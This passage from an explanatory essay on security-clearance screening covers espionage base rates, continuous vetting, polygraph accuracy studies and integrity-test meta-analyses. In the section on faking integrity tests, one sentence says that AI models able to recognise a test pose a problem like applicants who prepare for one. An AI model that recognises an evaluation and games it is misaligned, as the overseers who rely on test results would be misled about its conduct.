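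This comparison includes only spies. It suggests that a foreign service finds it easier to approach someone through a relative or business partner, as Guideline B assumes. It does not show how likely a person with relatives abroad is to become a spy, because that also depends on how many cleared people had such relatives and never betrayed anything.

The data on naturalized citizens allow something closer to a proper comparison. Naturalized citizens made up 17 percent of the 150 spies but 3.8 percent of the US population in 2000. The comparison is crude because the spies date back to 1947 and the relevant population is clearance holders, not everyone. Naturalized citizens probably make up a smaller share of clearance holders than of the whole population, in which case their risk relative to other clearance holders is higher than these figures suggest.

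The absolute risk would still be tiny. If the overall rate is 0.7 known spies per million cleared people a year, a group with four or five times its share of spies has a rate of around three per million. An agency that refused everyone in that group would turn away more than 300,000 people to prevent one known case of espionage a year. The guidelines instead direct attention to particular relatives, particular countries and the chance of pressure. The man whose mother lived in Iran belonged to a much smaller group, and his risk may have been many times higher, but nobody can work out how much higher from the number of spies caught.

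Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, argues that the benefits of government action against espionage should outweigh its costs. For clearances, those costs include losing the skills and languages of refused applicants. Officials can't estimate that loss without knowing how many of the refusals were mistakes.

Bias is easier to investigate than accuracy because it can be studied without establishing who would have betrayed secrets. If two applicants have similar debts and excuses, and only the white one gets a clearance, the difference needs explaining whatever either of them would have done later. *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues, 2022) recommends an independent review of a sample of applications to see whether racial bias affected the results. RAND's *A Diverse and Trusted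 Workforce* identifies places where bias could enter, including the information that the forms request and the language of the guidelines. It also found that investigators and adjudicators learn about cognitive bias but get no training module on dealing fairly with applicants from diverse backgrounds.

### Checking people again

One way to catch people who turn after they have been cleared is to keep checking them. The older American system did this at fixed intervals, about every 5 years for a Top Secret clearance and every 10 or 15 years for lower ones, but it worked poorly. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six people who went through vetting while they were spying. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations while selling documents to the Soviets and East Germans, despite a lavish lifestyle and conflicting stories about where the money came from. In 1990 investigators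 noticed the debts of David Boone, an Army cryptanalyst, and took away his access, but they did not suspect that he had been spying since 1988. The FBI caught him only in 1998.

Herbig and Wiskoff do not find this surprising, since background investigators are not looking for spies. They recommended spending more on people who already held clearances. Under the plan they described, the Automated Continuing Evaluation System, computers would continuously check every cleared person's credit, criminal record and foreign travel, and officials would open a full reinvestigation only when something turned up. They expected this to find some people whom the old system missed because they left their jobs before their five-year reinvestigation.

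The government has since adopted much of that idea under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal vetting that began in 2018. Its main change is continuous vetting, which replaces periodic reinvestigations with automated checks of criminal, terrorism, financial and public records. When a check produces an alert, staff at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency first determine whether it is valid and concerns the right person. If the alert is serious enough, investigators gather the facts and an adjudicator weighs them under the same 13 guidelines. The person may keep the clearance, perhaps after dealing with the problem, or the agency may suspend or revoke it.

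Frequent checks shorten the time in which a problem can go unnoticed but also create more opportunities for error. If a cleared person has a 1 percent chance each year of a false alert, such as one caused by a mistake in a credit file, the chance of at least one over a 20-year career is about 18 percent. With 4.18 million people enrolled, the same rate would produce nearly 42,000 false alerts a year. Most might take only a phone call to resolve, so the harm depends on whether officials suspend access before or after investigating.

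Financial records also do little to identify some kinds of spy. According to Herbig, 68 percent of the people who began spying after 1990 received no payment. The authorities intercepted some of them before they could be paid, but others did not want money. The Myerses refused payment because they admired Fidel Castro, so a computer checking their finances would have found no sudden wealth.

Colleagues can notice things that records do not contain. Workers at a naval air station in the Philippines reported a clerk named Michael Allen because he photocopied too much, spent freely and boasted about foreign agents. Investigators then filmed him stuffing classified documents into his clothes. But colleagues also ignore what they see. Carney recalled from prison that people twice walked in on him photographing documents, apologized for disturbing him, and left.

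Britain has moved more slowly than the United States toward continuous evaluation. Martin writes in his RUSI commentary that Cabinet Office policy requires a formal review of a Security Check only after ten years, and that a Developed Vetting clearance can run for seven. Backlogs often make the wait longer. He cites a 2023 report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, that criticized the vetting agency for slow clearances and blamed old computer systems and failed reform programs, among other things. Martin wants continuous evaluation to be a high priority, but calls it "largely aspirational".

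The Defense Department watches people who handle nuclear weapons even more closely, through its Personnel Reliability Program. Before approving a candidate for nuclear duties, a certifying official, usually a commander, interviews the candidate and reviews their security investigation, medical history, personnel file and competence. Once approved, the person must report anything that might affect their reliability, and so must supervisors, coworkers and medical staff. The official can suspend someone from nuclear duties at once, for instance because a new medicine causes drowsiness, and restore them when the problem has passed. The official decertifies anyone judged no longer to meet the standard.

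This program assesses fitness as well as loyalty, and it makes temporary removal ordinary. Cavanagh had reason to think admitting his debts would end his career. A technician who can report a difficult month and return to work the next has less reason to hide his problems, provided he believes his commander will treat a suspension as routine.

Agencies can also change the job. In 1986, after Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the US embassy in Moscow, had given classified information to the Soviets, the Marine Corps stopped sending guards to Eastern Bloc embassies unless they had already served at another embassy. Herbig and Wiskoff complain that personnel security persistently favors assessing the person over the position. They point to a 1993 survey in which intelligence specialists ranked the features of a job that make espionage more likely. The top four, all of which an agency can know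 before anyone applies, were the sensitivity of the information, the amount of contact with foreigners, how often the employee uses classified material, and the threat from foreign intelligence at that location.

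## How accurate is polygraph screening?

Credit files and colleagues' reports reveal only part of what a cleared person has done, so some agencies also use polygraphs, which record the body's reactions during questioning. Eleven federal agencies were screening employees with polygraphs when the National Research Council reviewed the practice for the Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories. The review committee advised against relying on the test to screen employees. Its chair, the statistician Stephen Fienberg, called the polygraph a "blunt instrument" in the National Academies' news release on the findings, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002).

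### What the machine records and what the examiner infers

A polygraph records the examinee's breathing through rubber tubes around the chest and abdomen, sweat through metal plates on the fingers, and blood pressure through a cuff. In *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a report for Congress, Cumming (2003) notes that nobody in the debate claims the machine measures deception. The examiner infers deception by comparing the examinee's reactions to different questions.

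In the comparison question test, a common polygraph format, the examiner mixes relevant questions, such as "Have you ever given secrets to a foreigner?", with questions that make almost everyone uneasy, such as "Have you ever stolen something small from work?" In theory, a spy worries more about the question on secrets than the one on theft, while a loyal employee does the opposite. A stronger reaction to the relevant questions therefore suggests deception, or at least a need for more questioning.

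The weakness of this theory is that a loyal employee may also react strongly to a question about espionage, because she knows a wrong result could end her career. The National Research Council found that none of the recorded responses is unique to lying, and that researchers had not seriously tried to test the theory behind the comparison.

The chart is also only part of the examination. Before the test, the examiner goes over the questions and tries to convince the examinee that the machine will detect any lie, sometimes with a rigged demonstration. If the chart shows a strong reaction, the examiner asks what could explain it. FBI officials told the National Research Council that an applicant might be rejected for admitting a felony, for revealing something left off the application, for seeming to try to evade detection, or for a chart that looked deceptive. Only the last clearly depends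 on the machine, so an agency's failure rate doesn't show how many people had charts that looked deceptive.

### Why a general question is harder to score

An investigator who knows that a file has gone missing can ask, "Did you take the file home yesterday?" Both people know what would count as a truthful answer. Screening uses broader questions, such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?", where a truthful answer is much harder to define. The National Research Council gives the example of an employee who once carried a classified report outside a secured area for a minute without wrapping it properly. She may remember this and react to the question, while a colleague who did the same thing feels nothing, so their charts would differ.

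General wording also makes reactions to the relevant and comparison questions harder to tell apart, because in screening both questions are about the person's whole life. In a theft investigation, only the comparison question is that broad, and the relevant question is about one act. Investigators of a known crime can also use a test format based on details only the culprit would recognize, such as which window the burglar used. A screening examiner usually has no such details to ask about.

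An examiner who correctly suspects a lie may still pursue the wrong question. The National Research Council found inconsistent evidence on whether examiners could tell which answer was false. For example, a spy who reacts to a question about foreign contacts might satisfy the examiner by confessing to an unreported dinner with a foreign colleague, and face no further questions about the documents he sold.

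Job applicants pose a further problem because the agency wants to predict what they will do. The National Research Council knew of no study that had tested such predictions by comparing the polygraph scores of people an agency hired with their later security violations. It also found no stated theory that plausibly connected a past act such as drug use with a future one such as revealing secrets.

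### The 57 studies

The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of which involved specific incidents. Most were laboratory experiments in which some volunteers committed a mock crime and lied about it, while others were innocent.

The National Research Council compared the studies using an accuracy index that does not depend on where each examiner set the cut-off for calling someone deceptive. The index is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of liars the test flags against the share of truthful people it flags at every possible cut-off. Guessing gives an area of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. An index of 0.90 means that a randomly chosen liar will have a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truthful person nine times out of ten.

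A test with an accuracy index of 0.90 gets about 82 percent of results right, not 90 percent, when the cut-off is set to be equally accurate for truthful and deceptive examinees. The percentage of correct results is a poor guide in screening, since an examiner who passed everyone untested would also score very high.

The National Research Council compiled results from 3,099 laboratory examinations and 582 field examinations from the files of police forces and other examiners. The median accuracy index was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in the field. In studies with a cut-off that flagged about 10 percent of truthful people, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 percent.

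The committee thought that even these figures were too high. It judged that most of the relevant studies fell below the standard the main US science funders normally require. The laboratory volunteers, many of them students, had little to lose if they failed. Practitioners argue that higher stakes make the test more accurate because a frightened liar reacts more. But a frightened innocent person may also react more, and the committee found no good evidence that fear increases liars' reactions by a larger amount.

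The field studies have a different bias, which resembles the selective labels problem and makes the test look more accurate than it is. Researchers often rely on confessions to establish who was lying. When a guilty suspect fails the test, the examiner presses him, and if he confesses, the researchers count a correct result. A guilty suspect who passes is less likely to confess, so the study is less likely to include the test's error.

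The 57 studies provided very little evidence on screening itself. Four imitated it by asking general questions after a mock incident. One of these tested the Energy Department's format, the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, and reported an accuracy index of 0.90. But examiners in that study questioned truthful volunteers who had failed, looking for an innocent explanation, and the researchers dropped some of them from the results. Nobody looked for similar reasons to drop correct results, so the study understated the false positives.

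The only study of real screening covered 769 polygraph tests of applicants for security posts at Atlanta's airport, and gave an accuracy index of 0.81. The study fell short of the committee's minimum standard and was not among the 57 studies. The applicants answered questions about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, which are far more common than espionage and easier to define.

Very little research had examined whether the polygraph is equally accurate for different groups. In one set of examinations from training classes at a Defense Department institute, false positives were significantly more common among truthful Black examinees than among truthful white ones, but no report on those data was available. A published study of 375 tests from the same institute found no reliable difference in accuracy.

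The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents can distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when examinees have not learned to defeat them. It declined to extend that finding to screening, where accuracy is almost certainly lower by an unknown amount. Examinees can also deliberately make the test less accurate, and trained spies have the strongest reason to try.

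### Ten thousand employees and ten spies

The National Research Council worked through an example in which an agency tests 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, using a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the evidence suggests. The agency can choose a strict cut-off that catches most of the spies or a lenient one that passes most of the loyal employees.

| Cut-off | Result | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
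|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Strict | Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Lenient | Fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Lenient | Pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

With the strict cut-off, the positive predictive value is 8/1,606, or about 0.5 percent, so roughly 200 loyal employees fail for every spy caught. The lenient cut-off raises it to 2/41, or about 4.9 percent, but 39 loyal employees still fail, and eight of the ten spies pass and keep their access. A cut-off in between catches five spies and fails 340 loyal employees, for a positive predictive value of about 1.4 percent.

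If half of a group of criminal suspects were guilty, 83 percent of those who failed the test at the same strict cut-off would be guilty. A police officer may therefore have had good results with the polygraph, but those results are a bad reason to use it on the staff of a weapons laboratory.

A pass is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. Before the test, each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. For those who pass at the lenient cut-off, the chance falls only to 8 in 9,959, or about 1 in 1,245. An agency that relaxed its other precautions for people who passed would lose protection on the basis of very little information.

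The example also assumes a high proportion of spies. The National Research Council mentions that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. If one employee in 100,000 were a spy, the strict cut-off would fail about 20,000 loyal people for every spy caught.

Doctors can often follow a positive result from an imperfect test with a more accurate test, but the National Research Council points out that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. To find the 8 spies, the agency has to investigate all 1,606 people who failed, and the spies have presumably already passed a background investigation.

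An agency needs to choose deliberately the cut-off for calling someone deceptive, but the National Research Council's committee found little awareness among officials that they had a choice. Examiners can also shift the cut-off without meaning to. In an experiment the committee described, six interpreters rated the charts of 15 guilty and 15 innocent people on an eight-point scale of confidence. If all six had called people deceptive from the same point on that scale, the share of innocent people flagged would have ranged from 27 to 76 percent, depending on the interpreter.

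### The case for the polygraph

Defenders of the polygraph can accept that it is bad at identifying spies and still want to keep it, because people tell examiners things they would not tell an ordinary interviewer. Cumming cites a 1983 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which found that the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) used the polygraph mainly to encourage admissions. The NSA's adjudicators gave the most weight to what the person said before or after the test. A committee under the Director of Central Intelligence had concluded that the polygraph was the most productive background investigation technique.

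The polygraph may also deter planted agents from applying, and an employee tempted to sell documents may decide against it because he expects another test. The National Research Council accepted, based on field reports and indirect evidence, that both effects were likely. Nobody knows how large they are, partly because a spy who never applied leaves no record. The test can also deter honest people, such as a physicist with other job offers who turns down a weapons laboratory because she doesn't want to risk a false positive.

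According to Cumming, the American Polygraph Association, the largest association of examiners, cited 80 research projects that found the test 80 to 98 percent accurate. The association argued that a screening test records the same bodily measures as a test in a criminal investigation, so there was no reason to expect the results to be much less accurate. The measures are the same, but the committee worried mainly about the questions.

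The Council's review also led the association to commission its own. *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques* (Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) pooled 3,723 examinations for the association's board. It estimated that tests covering several separate topics, as screening tests usually do, are 85 percent accurate (95 percent confidence interval: 77 to 93 percent). The association represents people who earn their living from polygraph tests, which is a reason for caution but does not show that the figure is wrong.

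Even if the association's 85 percent accuracy figure were right, most people who failed screening would be loyal. In a workforce of about 10,000 that included 10 spies, a test that was 85 percent accurate for spies and loyal employees alike would catch 8 or 9 of the spies and fail about 1,500 loyal employees. Only about 0.6 percent of those who failed would be spies, a share known as the test's positive predictive value. At 93 percent accuracy, the top of the association's interval, it would be about 1.3 percent.

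A later meta-analysis of 138 datasets was also favorable to the comparison question test. It found higher accuracy when examinees were more motivated, which supports the practitioners' argument about stakes, but it also warned that problems within the profession lower accuracy in practice. *Current status of forensic lie detection* (2019), an article in *Law and Human Behavior*, concluded instead that the quality of research had changed little since the Council's review, that supporters of the test had misrepresented the review, and that the review's main conclusions still stood. This dispute is largely about tests in criminal cases. *Does the polygraph work*, a page on a polygraph trade site, fairly points out that the most impressive figures come from tests about a single event, while the most damaging criticism is aimed at screening.

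### A useful test that people have to believe in

The National Research Council argued that a polygraph test can be useful without being accurate, because people confess when they think the machine will catch them. It found no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to an inert machine they believe is one. If there is no difference, an agency that uses the polygraph to get admissions is relying on the machine's reputation for accuracy, which good research could destroy.

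Admissions can also make the test look more accurate than it is. Among the first 2,000 people tested in the Energy Department's program, 85 had suspicious charts, and examiners cleared all 85 after they admitted to minor infractions, such as careless talk at home. Some officials took these admissions as proof of high accuracy, but the National Research Council disagreed. If the test was meant to detect spies, all 85 were false positives, assuming that none of them was hiding something worse. The council also asked how many of the other 1,915 would have admitted an infraction under the same questioning, which matters if the test was meant to detect any infraction. Officials had repeatedly said that almost everyone with a clearance has committed at least one, and if all 2,000 had, the test missed 1,915 of them.

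Officials who overrate the test may also treat a pass as proof of loyalty and neglect other precautions. The committee worried about this more than it valued the extra admissions that come from examinees' belief in the test. It also noted that the officials who run security programs may have to take the test themselves. That makes it hard to keep examinees convinced that the test works while making sure those officials know how often it fails.

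### Failure rates and missed spies

Agencies seem to have preferred lenient cut-offs. The National Research Council reports that 290 of 8,784 people tested in a Defense Department counterintelligence program, or about 3 percent, had significant reactions or provided substantive information. The FBI's director said in 2002 that the bureau had tested 700 employees after the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for 15 years, and that fewer than 1 percent still had unresolved results.

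In the committee's statistical model, a test that flags 3 percent of a mostly loyal workforce catches about half of the spies if its accuracy index is 0.90, and about a quarter if the index is 0.80. The committee thought that Hanssen would probably have passed if the FBI had tested him three times during those years. If each test had a 20 percent chance of catching him, as in the lenient example, and the results were independent, the chance of catching him at least once would have been 49 percent. The true figure may well be lower, because whatever helped him pass one test would probably have helped him pass the others.

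Critics of the polygraph often say, as Cumming records, that it failed to uncover Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow. Ana Montes, Cuba's agent in the Defense Intelligence Agency, had practiced for the test during her training. Cases like these are weak evidence about accuracy, since any imperfect test will miss some spies and the public rarely hears about the people it deterred from spying. They are better evidence against treating a pass as enough to clear someone, because a foreign service can prepare its agents for a test it knows is coming.

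Agencies that take failed tests seriously risk sidelining loyal employees. The National Research Council quotes a commission under William Webster, a former FBI director, which found that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in effect suspended, some for years, with "a devastating effect on morale". By the arithmetic above, nearly all of them were probably loyal. The Webster commission still wanted the FBI to use the polygraph more, but only on staff who could do the most damage, and never as the sole basis for action against an employee.

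### The 1988 Act and the Energy Department's rules

Congress had already restricted the polygraph in private employment through the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which generally bars employers from using it to screen applicants, largely because of doubts about its validity for that purpose. But the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) list several exemptions from the Act. It does not apply to governments testing their own employees. The federal government may also test the staff of defense, intelligence and atomic weapons contractors, and of any other contractor whose duties involve top secret information.

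On accuracy alone, this division is backward. Theft from shops is far more common than espionage, so real offenders would make up a larger share of the applicants who fail a shopkeeper's polygraph than of those who fail the government's. Congress's exemptions make more sense if missing a spy does much more damage than missing a thief.

The Energy Department began screening with polygraphs in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen secrets from its laboratories. By 2003 the program covered about 16,000 people. Congress told the department to take the Council's review into account when it wrote new rules, but in April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed to keep the program. Cumming reports that Abraham argued a failed test only triggered further investigation, the one use of screening results that the committee had been willing to accept.

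Most commenters opposed the plan, many of them citing the Council's findings. In 2006 the Department of Energy stopped general polygraph screening without specific cause. It kept the test for people whose files raised concerns about foreign ties, people taking up work with another agency that required one, investigations of particular incidents, and randomly chosen employees. The department justified random testing as a deterrent, citing the committee's remark that random tests probably deter people more than predictable ones do. Random testing still screens employees who are not under suspicion, though far fewer of them. The department rejected calls to abandon the polygraph altogether because it believed Congress had ordered it to have a polygraph program.

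That compromise was still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Employees with access to the most sensitive material undergo a counterintelligence evaluation at least every five years, which may include a polygraph. When the department adopted the rules, it kept its policy that nobody loses access solely because of a test result. But an employee who declines a polygraph about a specific incident normally loses access to the protected material, and the department also reviews whether to withdraw the person's clearance.

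## How well do integrity tests predict misconduct at work?

The 1988 Act seems to have pushed private employers from the polygraph to a cheaper alternative, the integrity test. *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for a House committee, says that 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses were using these questionnaires, mainly to hire shop staff and other less skilled workers.

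In some studies of integrity tests, employers tested applicants, hired them all regardless of score, and recorded who got into trouble. These studies show how people who failed the test behaved once hired, which no clearance agency can find out about the people it refuses.

### Overt and personality-based tests

Some questions on overt tests are about attitudes, such as "Do you think it is stealing to take small items home from work?" Others ask whether the applicant has ever stolen anything.

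Personality-based tests hide their purpose. An applicant may have to say how often he blushes or makes his bed, or mark "I like to take chances" as true or false, and the publisher infers from his answers how reliable he is likely to be. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt suspected in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992) that both kinds of test mostly measure conscientiousness, the trait of being careful, dependable and responsible.

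Both kinds of test assume that some people are more inclined to misbehave than others wherever they work. *Clusters of general counterproductive behavior and associated personality profiles* (2026) supports this, describing theft, aggression and dishonesty as having "a substantial dispositional basis". But the workplace matters too. The Office of Technology Assessment cites research in which employees who thought their employer dishonest, unfair and uncaring were significantly more involved in theft. A test given before hiring cannot measure how a future manager will treat the applicant.

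### Two meta-analyses

*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993) pooled 665 validity coefficients from more than 180 studies, technical reports and personal communications. Ones and two colleagues did the analysis for the Defense Department center that also keeps the database of American spies, and published it in a journal the next year. None of the three had worked for a test publisher, but they depended on publishers for much of their material. Only 247 of the coefficients came from the published literature, and some publishers sent only computer printouts.

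In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) were much more selective, keeping only 104 studies that met professional standards for validating a test. About half of those studies were by authors outside the companies that publish the tests. The paper's estimates were lower throughout.

| Corrected correlation with | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
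|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Misconduct, all measures | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Misconduct that people report themselves | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Misconduct from other sources | 0.32 | 0.15 in employee records, 0.11 in reports by others |

In both meta-analyses, the tests correlate much more strongly with misconduct that people admit to than with misconduct on record. Records understate the tests' accuracy because employers don't catch everyone who steals. Admissions probably overstate it, because the same person completes the test and the misconduct questionnaire, often on the same day, and some overt tests also ask about past misconduct. In one group of studies that Ones and colleagues pooled, current employees took an overt test and reported their own misconduct at about the same time, and the corrected correlation was 0.99. A correlation this close to 1 suggests that the two questionnaires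 measured much the same thing.

Employers need to predict how applicants will behave, so the most relevant studies are those that tested applicants and later checked their conduct without relying on admissions. From these studies, Ones and colleagues estimated a correlation with general misconduct of 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based ones. For theft alone, the correlation for overt tests was only 0.13. Records of theft are probably unreliable, but even correcting for very low reliability would raise the estimate only to 0.20. The tests are therefore better at identifying people who will skip work or break rules than at identifying thieves, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to screen for a single rare and serious act.

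Results also seem to depend on who did the research. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a corrected correlation between integrity test scores and job performance of 0.27 in test publishers' studies and 0.12 in other studies. Ones and colleagues had found almost no difference between published and unpublished studies, but that comparison doesn't separate test publishers' research from other people's, because test publishers' staff write journal articles too. The gap between 0.27 and 0.12 doesn't prove that test publishers manipulated their results. They may have run their studies under better conditions, or they may have withheld disappointing ones. Test publishers still do research in this field. Three of the four people who wrote *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues, 2026) work for one, Hogan Assessment Systems.

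The publishers answered the 2012 results in the same issue of the journal, in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012). They said the new meta-analysis had confirmed that the tests are meaningfully related to misconduct, and blamed its more cautious conclusions on its limited scope. *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran, 2012) objected that the meta-analysis used only part of the available data, counted some scales that are not integrity tests, and contained analytical errors. Van Iddekinge's team replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30 percent of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 meta-analysis met their criteria.

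Both sides agree that the tests predict misconduct better than chance, but they disagree about how well. Outsiders will find that hard to settle while many of the original studies remain unpublished. The lower estimates seem safer for a gatekeeper to use, because the studies behind them had to meet an explicit standard.

### What statistical correction does

Most of these figures are higher than the correlations researchers observed. For applicants whose supervisors later rated their work, Ones and colleagues observed an average correlation of 0.25 but reported 0.41, which they reached in two steps.

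The first step corrects for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and this noise makes any real link between test scores and performance look weaker. Researchers therefore divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.52, the correlation rises from 0.25 to about 0.35.

The second step allows for range restriction. If a store hires mostly high scorers, its staff will have similar scores, and a link that is plain among all applicants will look weaker among the staff. If *u* is the spread of scores among the people studied divided by the spread among all applicants, then

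corrected correlation = (*r*/*u*) / √(1 + *r*²(1/*u*² − 1)).

Ones and colleagues used an average *u* of 0.81, which brings 0.35 up to about 0.41.

The corrected figure is the better guide to how the test works on applicants if the assumptions are right, but it overstates the test's accuracy if they are wrong. The value of *u* is the weaker assumption, since Ones and colleagues had only 79 measurements of it to cover all 665 coefficients. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found so little data on range restriction that they left the correction for it out of their main estimates. In their analysis, the first step raised the correlation with job performance from 0.12 to 0.15, and a trial of the second raised it to 0.18.

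The newest reanalysis also casts doubt on the second step. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reexamined the evidence on many hiring methods and concluded that earlier researchers had often overcorrected for range restriction. According to summaries by two personnel companies, Master-HR and Hudson Solutions, the estimate for integrity tests fell from 0.41 to 0.31. Both figures measure how well the tests predict job performance, so they do not settle the dispute about misconduct.

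### Turning a correlation into errors

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a chain of stores, that 5 percent of them would do something seriously wrong if hired, and that 20 percent fail the test. Suppose also that the correlation between failing and doing wrong, each counted as yes or no, is 0.15. If *p* is the share of wrongdoers, *q* the share who fail and *r* the correlation, then

share who are wrongdoers and fail = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

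This comes to 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.087, or about 0.023, which is 23 people in 1,000.

| | Wrongdoers | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 23 | 177 | 200 |
| Pass | 27 | 773 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The test misses more than half of the wrongdoers, and 177 of the 200 people who fail would have behaved well. But it does catch 23 wrongdoers, compared with about 10 if the chain had failed 200 people at random.

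The example gives only a sense of scale, because a published coefficient of 0.32 or 0.41 can't go straight into this formula. Published coefficients usually relate graded scores to graded outcomes, and a correlation between two yes-or-no variables is normally lower for the same underlying relationship. Its maximum can also be below 1. If all 50 wrongdoers in the example failed, the correlation would still be only 0.46, because 150 other people would fail too.

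### People who failed and got the job anyway

The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed studies in which employers hired everyone who took an integrity test and then watched for theft. Employers caught between 2 and 10 percent of the new staff stealing. They caught at most 6 percent of those who had passed the test and between 3 and 27 percent of those who had failed. The other 73 to 97 percent of those who had failed were never found to have stolen anything.

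Publishers objected that many of these people may have been thieves whom nobody caught. The objection has some merit, because 35 percent of retail employees in a survey funded by the National Institute of Justice admitted to some kind of theft from their employer. But the most common kind was misusing the staff discount, which 28.9 percent admitted to, while only 6.6 percent said they had taken merchandise. The share of failed tests that were mistakes therefore depends on whether an employer counts discount misuse as theft.

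Detection is less of a problem in studies of broader misconduct, because an employer knows whom it has fired. In three such studies, 18 to 29 percent of the people later fired for cause had passed the test. In two of them, 22 and 29 percent of the employees with no such record had failed it. These results are better than those in the invented example, but most rejections would still be mistakes. If 75 percent of 50 wrongdoers and 25 percent of 950 other people fail a test, it rejects about 38 wrongdoers and 238 others.

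The Office of Technology Assessment considered all of these studies flawed and noted that the tests' publishers had done most of the research. It concluded that the evidence neither clearly supported nor refuted the claim that the tests predict dishonesty. It also reported that 30 to 60 percent of people who take an integrity test fail it. In *Integrity Testing*, an article for a security magazine, Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990) warned that the Office's report might mislead businesses and state legislatures. All three later signed the publishers' 2012 reply.

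### Can applicants fake the answers?

The right answers on overt tests are often easy to guess, and applicants seem to hold back. Ones and colleagues found that overt scores correlated at 0.54 with the thefts current employees admitted to, but only at 0.42 with those applicants admitted to. They took this as a sign that applicants are less willing to confess.

Faking does not seem to ruin the tests, though. The estimate of 0.39 for overt tests and general misconduct comes from applicants, who had good reason to present themselves well. The tests were also more accurate for more complex jobs, with a correlation of 0.68 for the most complex jobs and 0.43 for the simplest, although the first figure came from only 21 studies. Ones and colleagues had thought the tests might be less accurate for complex jobs because those applicants might be better at faking.

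One possible explanation is that if everyone exaggerates by about the same amount, the ranking of applicants barely changes. Another is that some people who steal think everyone does, so they don't realize their answers stand out. But an average correlation doesn't show how well the tests work on the few applicants who know exactly what the test is for and prepare for it, and those may be the ones an employer most needs to stop. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that applicants might get better at answering over time. AI models that can recognize a test pose a similar problem.

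Overt tests can also give people lower scores for answering honestly. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of a person who once stole, lied about it on a first test, and has since reformed. If he admits the theft on a second test, his score may go down.

### Why an employer can still gain

*"Integrity testing" for personnel selection* (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 1993) argued that the tests wrongly identify too many people as potential thieves, even on the most charitable assumptions. Ones and colleagues had already answered a similar objection, which they said assumes that employers would hire every applicant if there were no test. Most employers have more applicants than jobs, they said, so they will turn away some honest people with or without a test.

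Suppose the chain in the example has 800 jobs for its 1,000 applicants. If it fills them by lottery, it can expect to hire 40 wrongdoers and 760 honest people. If it hires the 800 who pass the test, it gets 27 wrongdoers and 773 honest people. If each wrongdoer costs the chain $5,000, an invented figure, the test saves $65,000. Testing all the applicants at $10 each costs $10,000, so the chain gains $55,000 overall. It gains this even though 177 of the 200 people the test rejects are honest, which is 13 fewer honest people than the lottery would reject.

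The argument holds only if the chain has more applicants than jobs. If it had 1,000 jobs to fill, using the test would leave 200 of them empty. The chain would avoid hiring 23 wrongdoers, saving $115,000, but would also lose 177 honest workers. After paying for the tests, it would come out ahead only if the loss of each honest worker cost it less than about $600.

A lottery also spreads its mistakes across more people than a test does. If an honest woman applies to five stores and each rejects one applicant in five at random, the chance that all five reject her is 1 in 3,125. If all five use the same test and she answers it the same way each time, then if one store rejects her, the other four will too. The Office of Technology Assessment warned of this in 1990, noting that interviews and references are also unreliable but are less likely to be wrong about the same person every time. Each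 store's average gain is the same whether the mistakes are spread out or fall repeatedly on the same honest people.

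## What justifies refusing someone who has done nothing wrong?

A store can justify rejecting an honest applicant by the money its test saves on average, but that gives the applicant little reason to accept the decision. Agencies that refuse clearances also turn away some innocent people for a general benefit, and they have had to defend this in court. The leading case concerns Thomas Egan, who lost his job at the Trident submarine base after almost 20 months.

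### The *Egan* decision

In February 1983 the Navy told Egan that it intended to deny him a clearance. He answered in writing and sent favorable material from his supervisors, but officials were not persuaded. They removed him from his job in July, before the Navy's own appeals board had ruled on his case. Egan then appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees. Its presiding official ruled for him because the Navy had not listed its criteria or shown that it had weighed his record against the interests of national security. The full Board reversed that ruling, and a federal appeals court reversed the Board.

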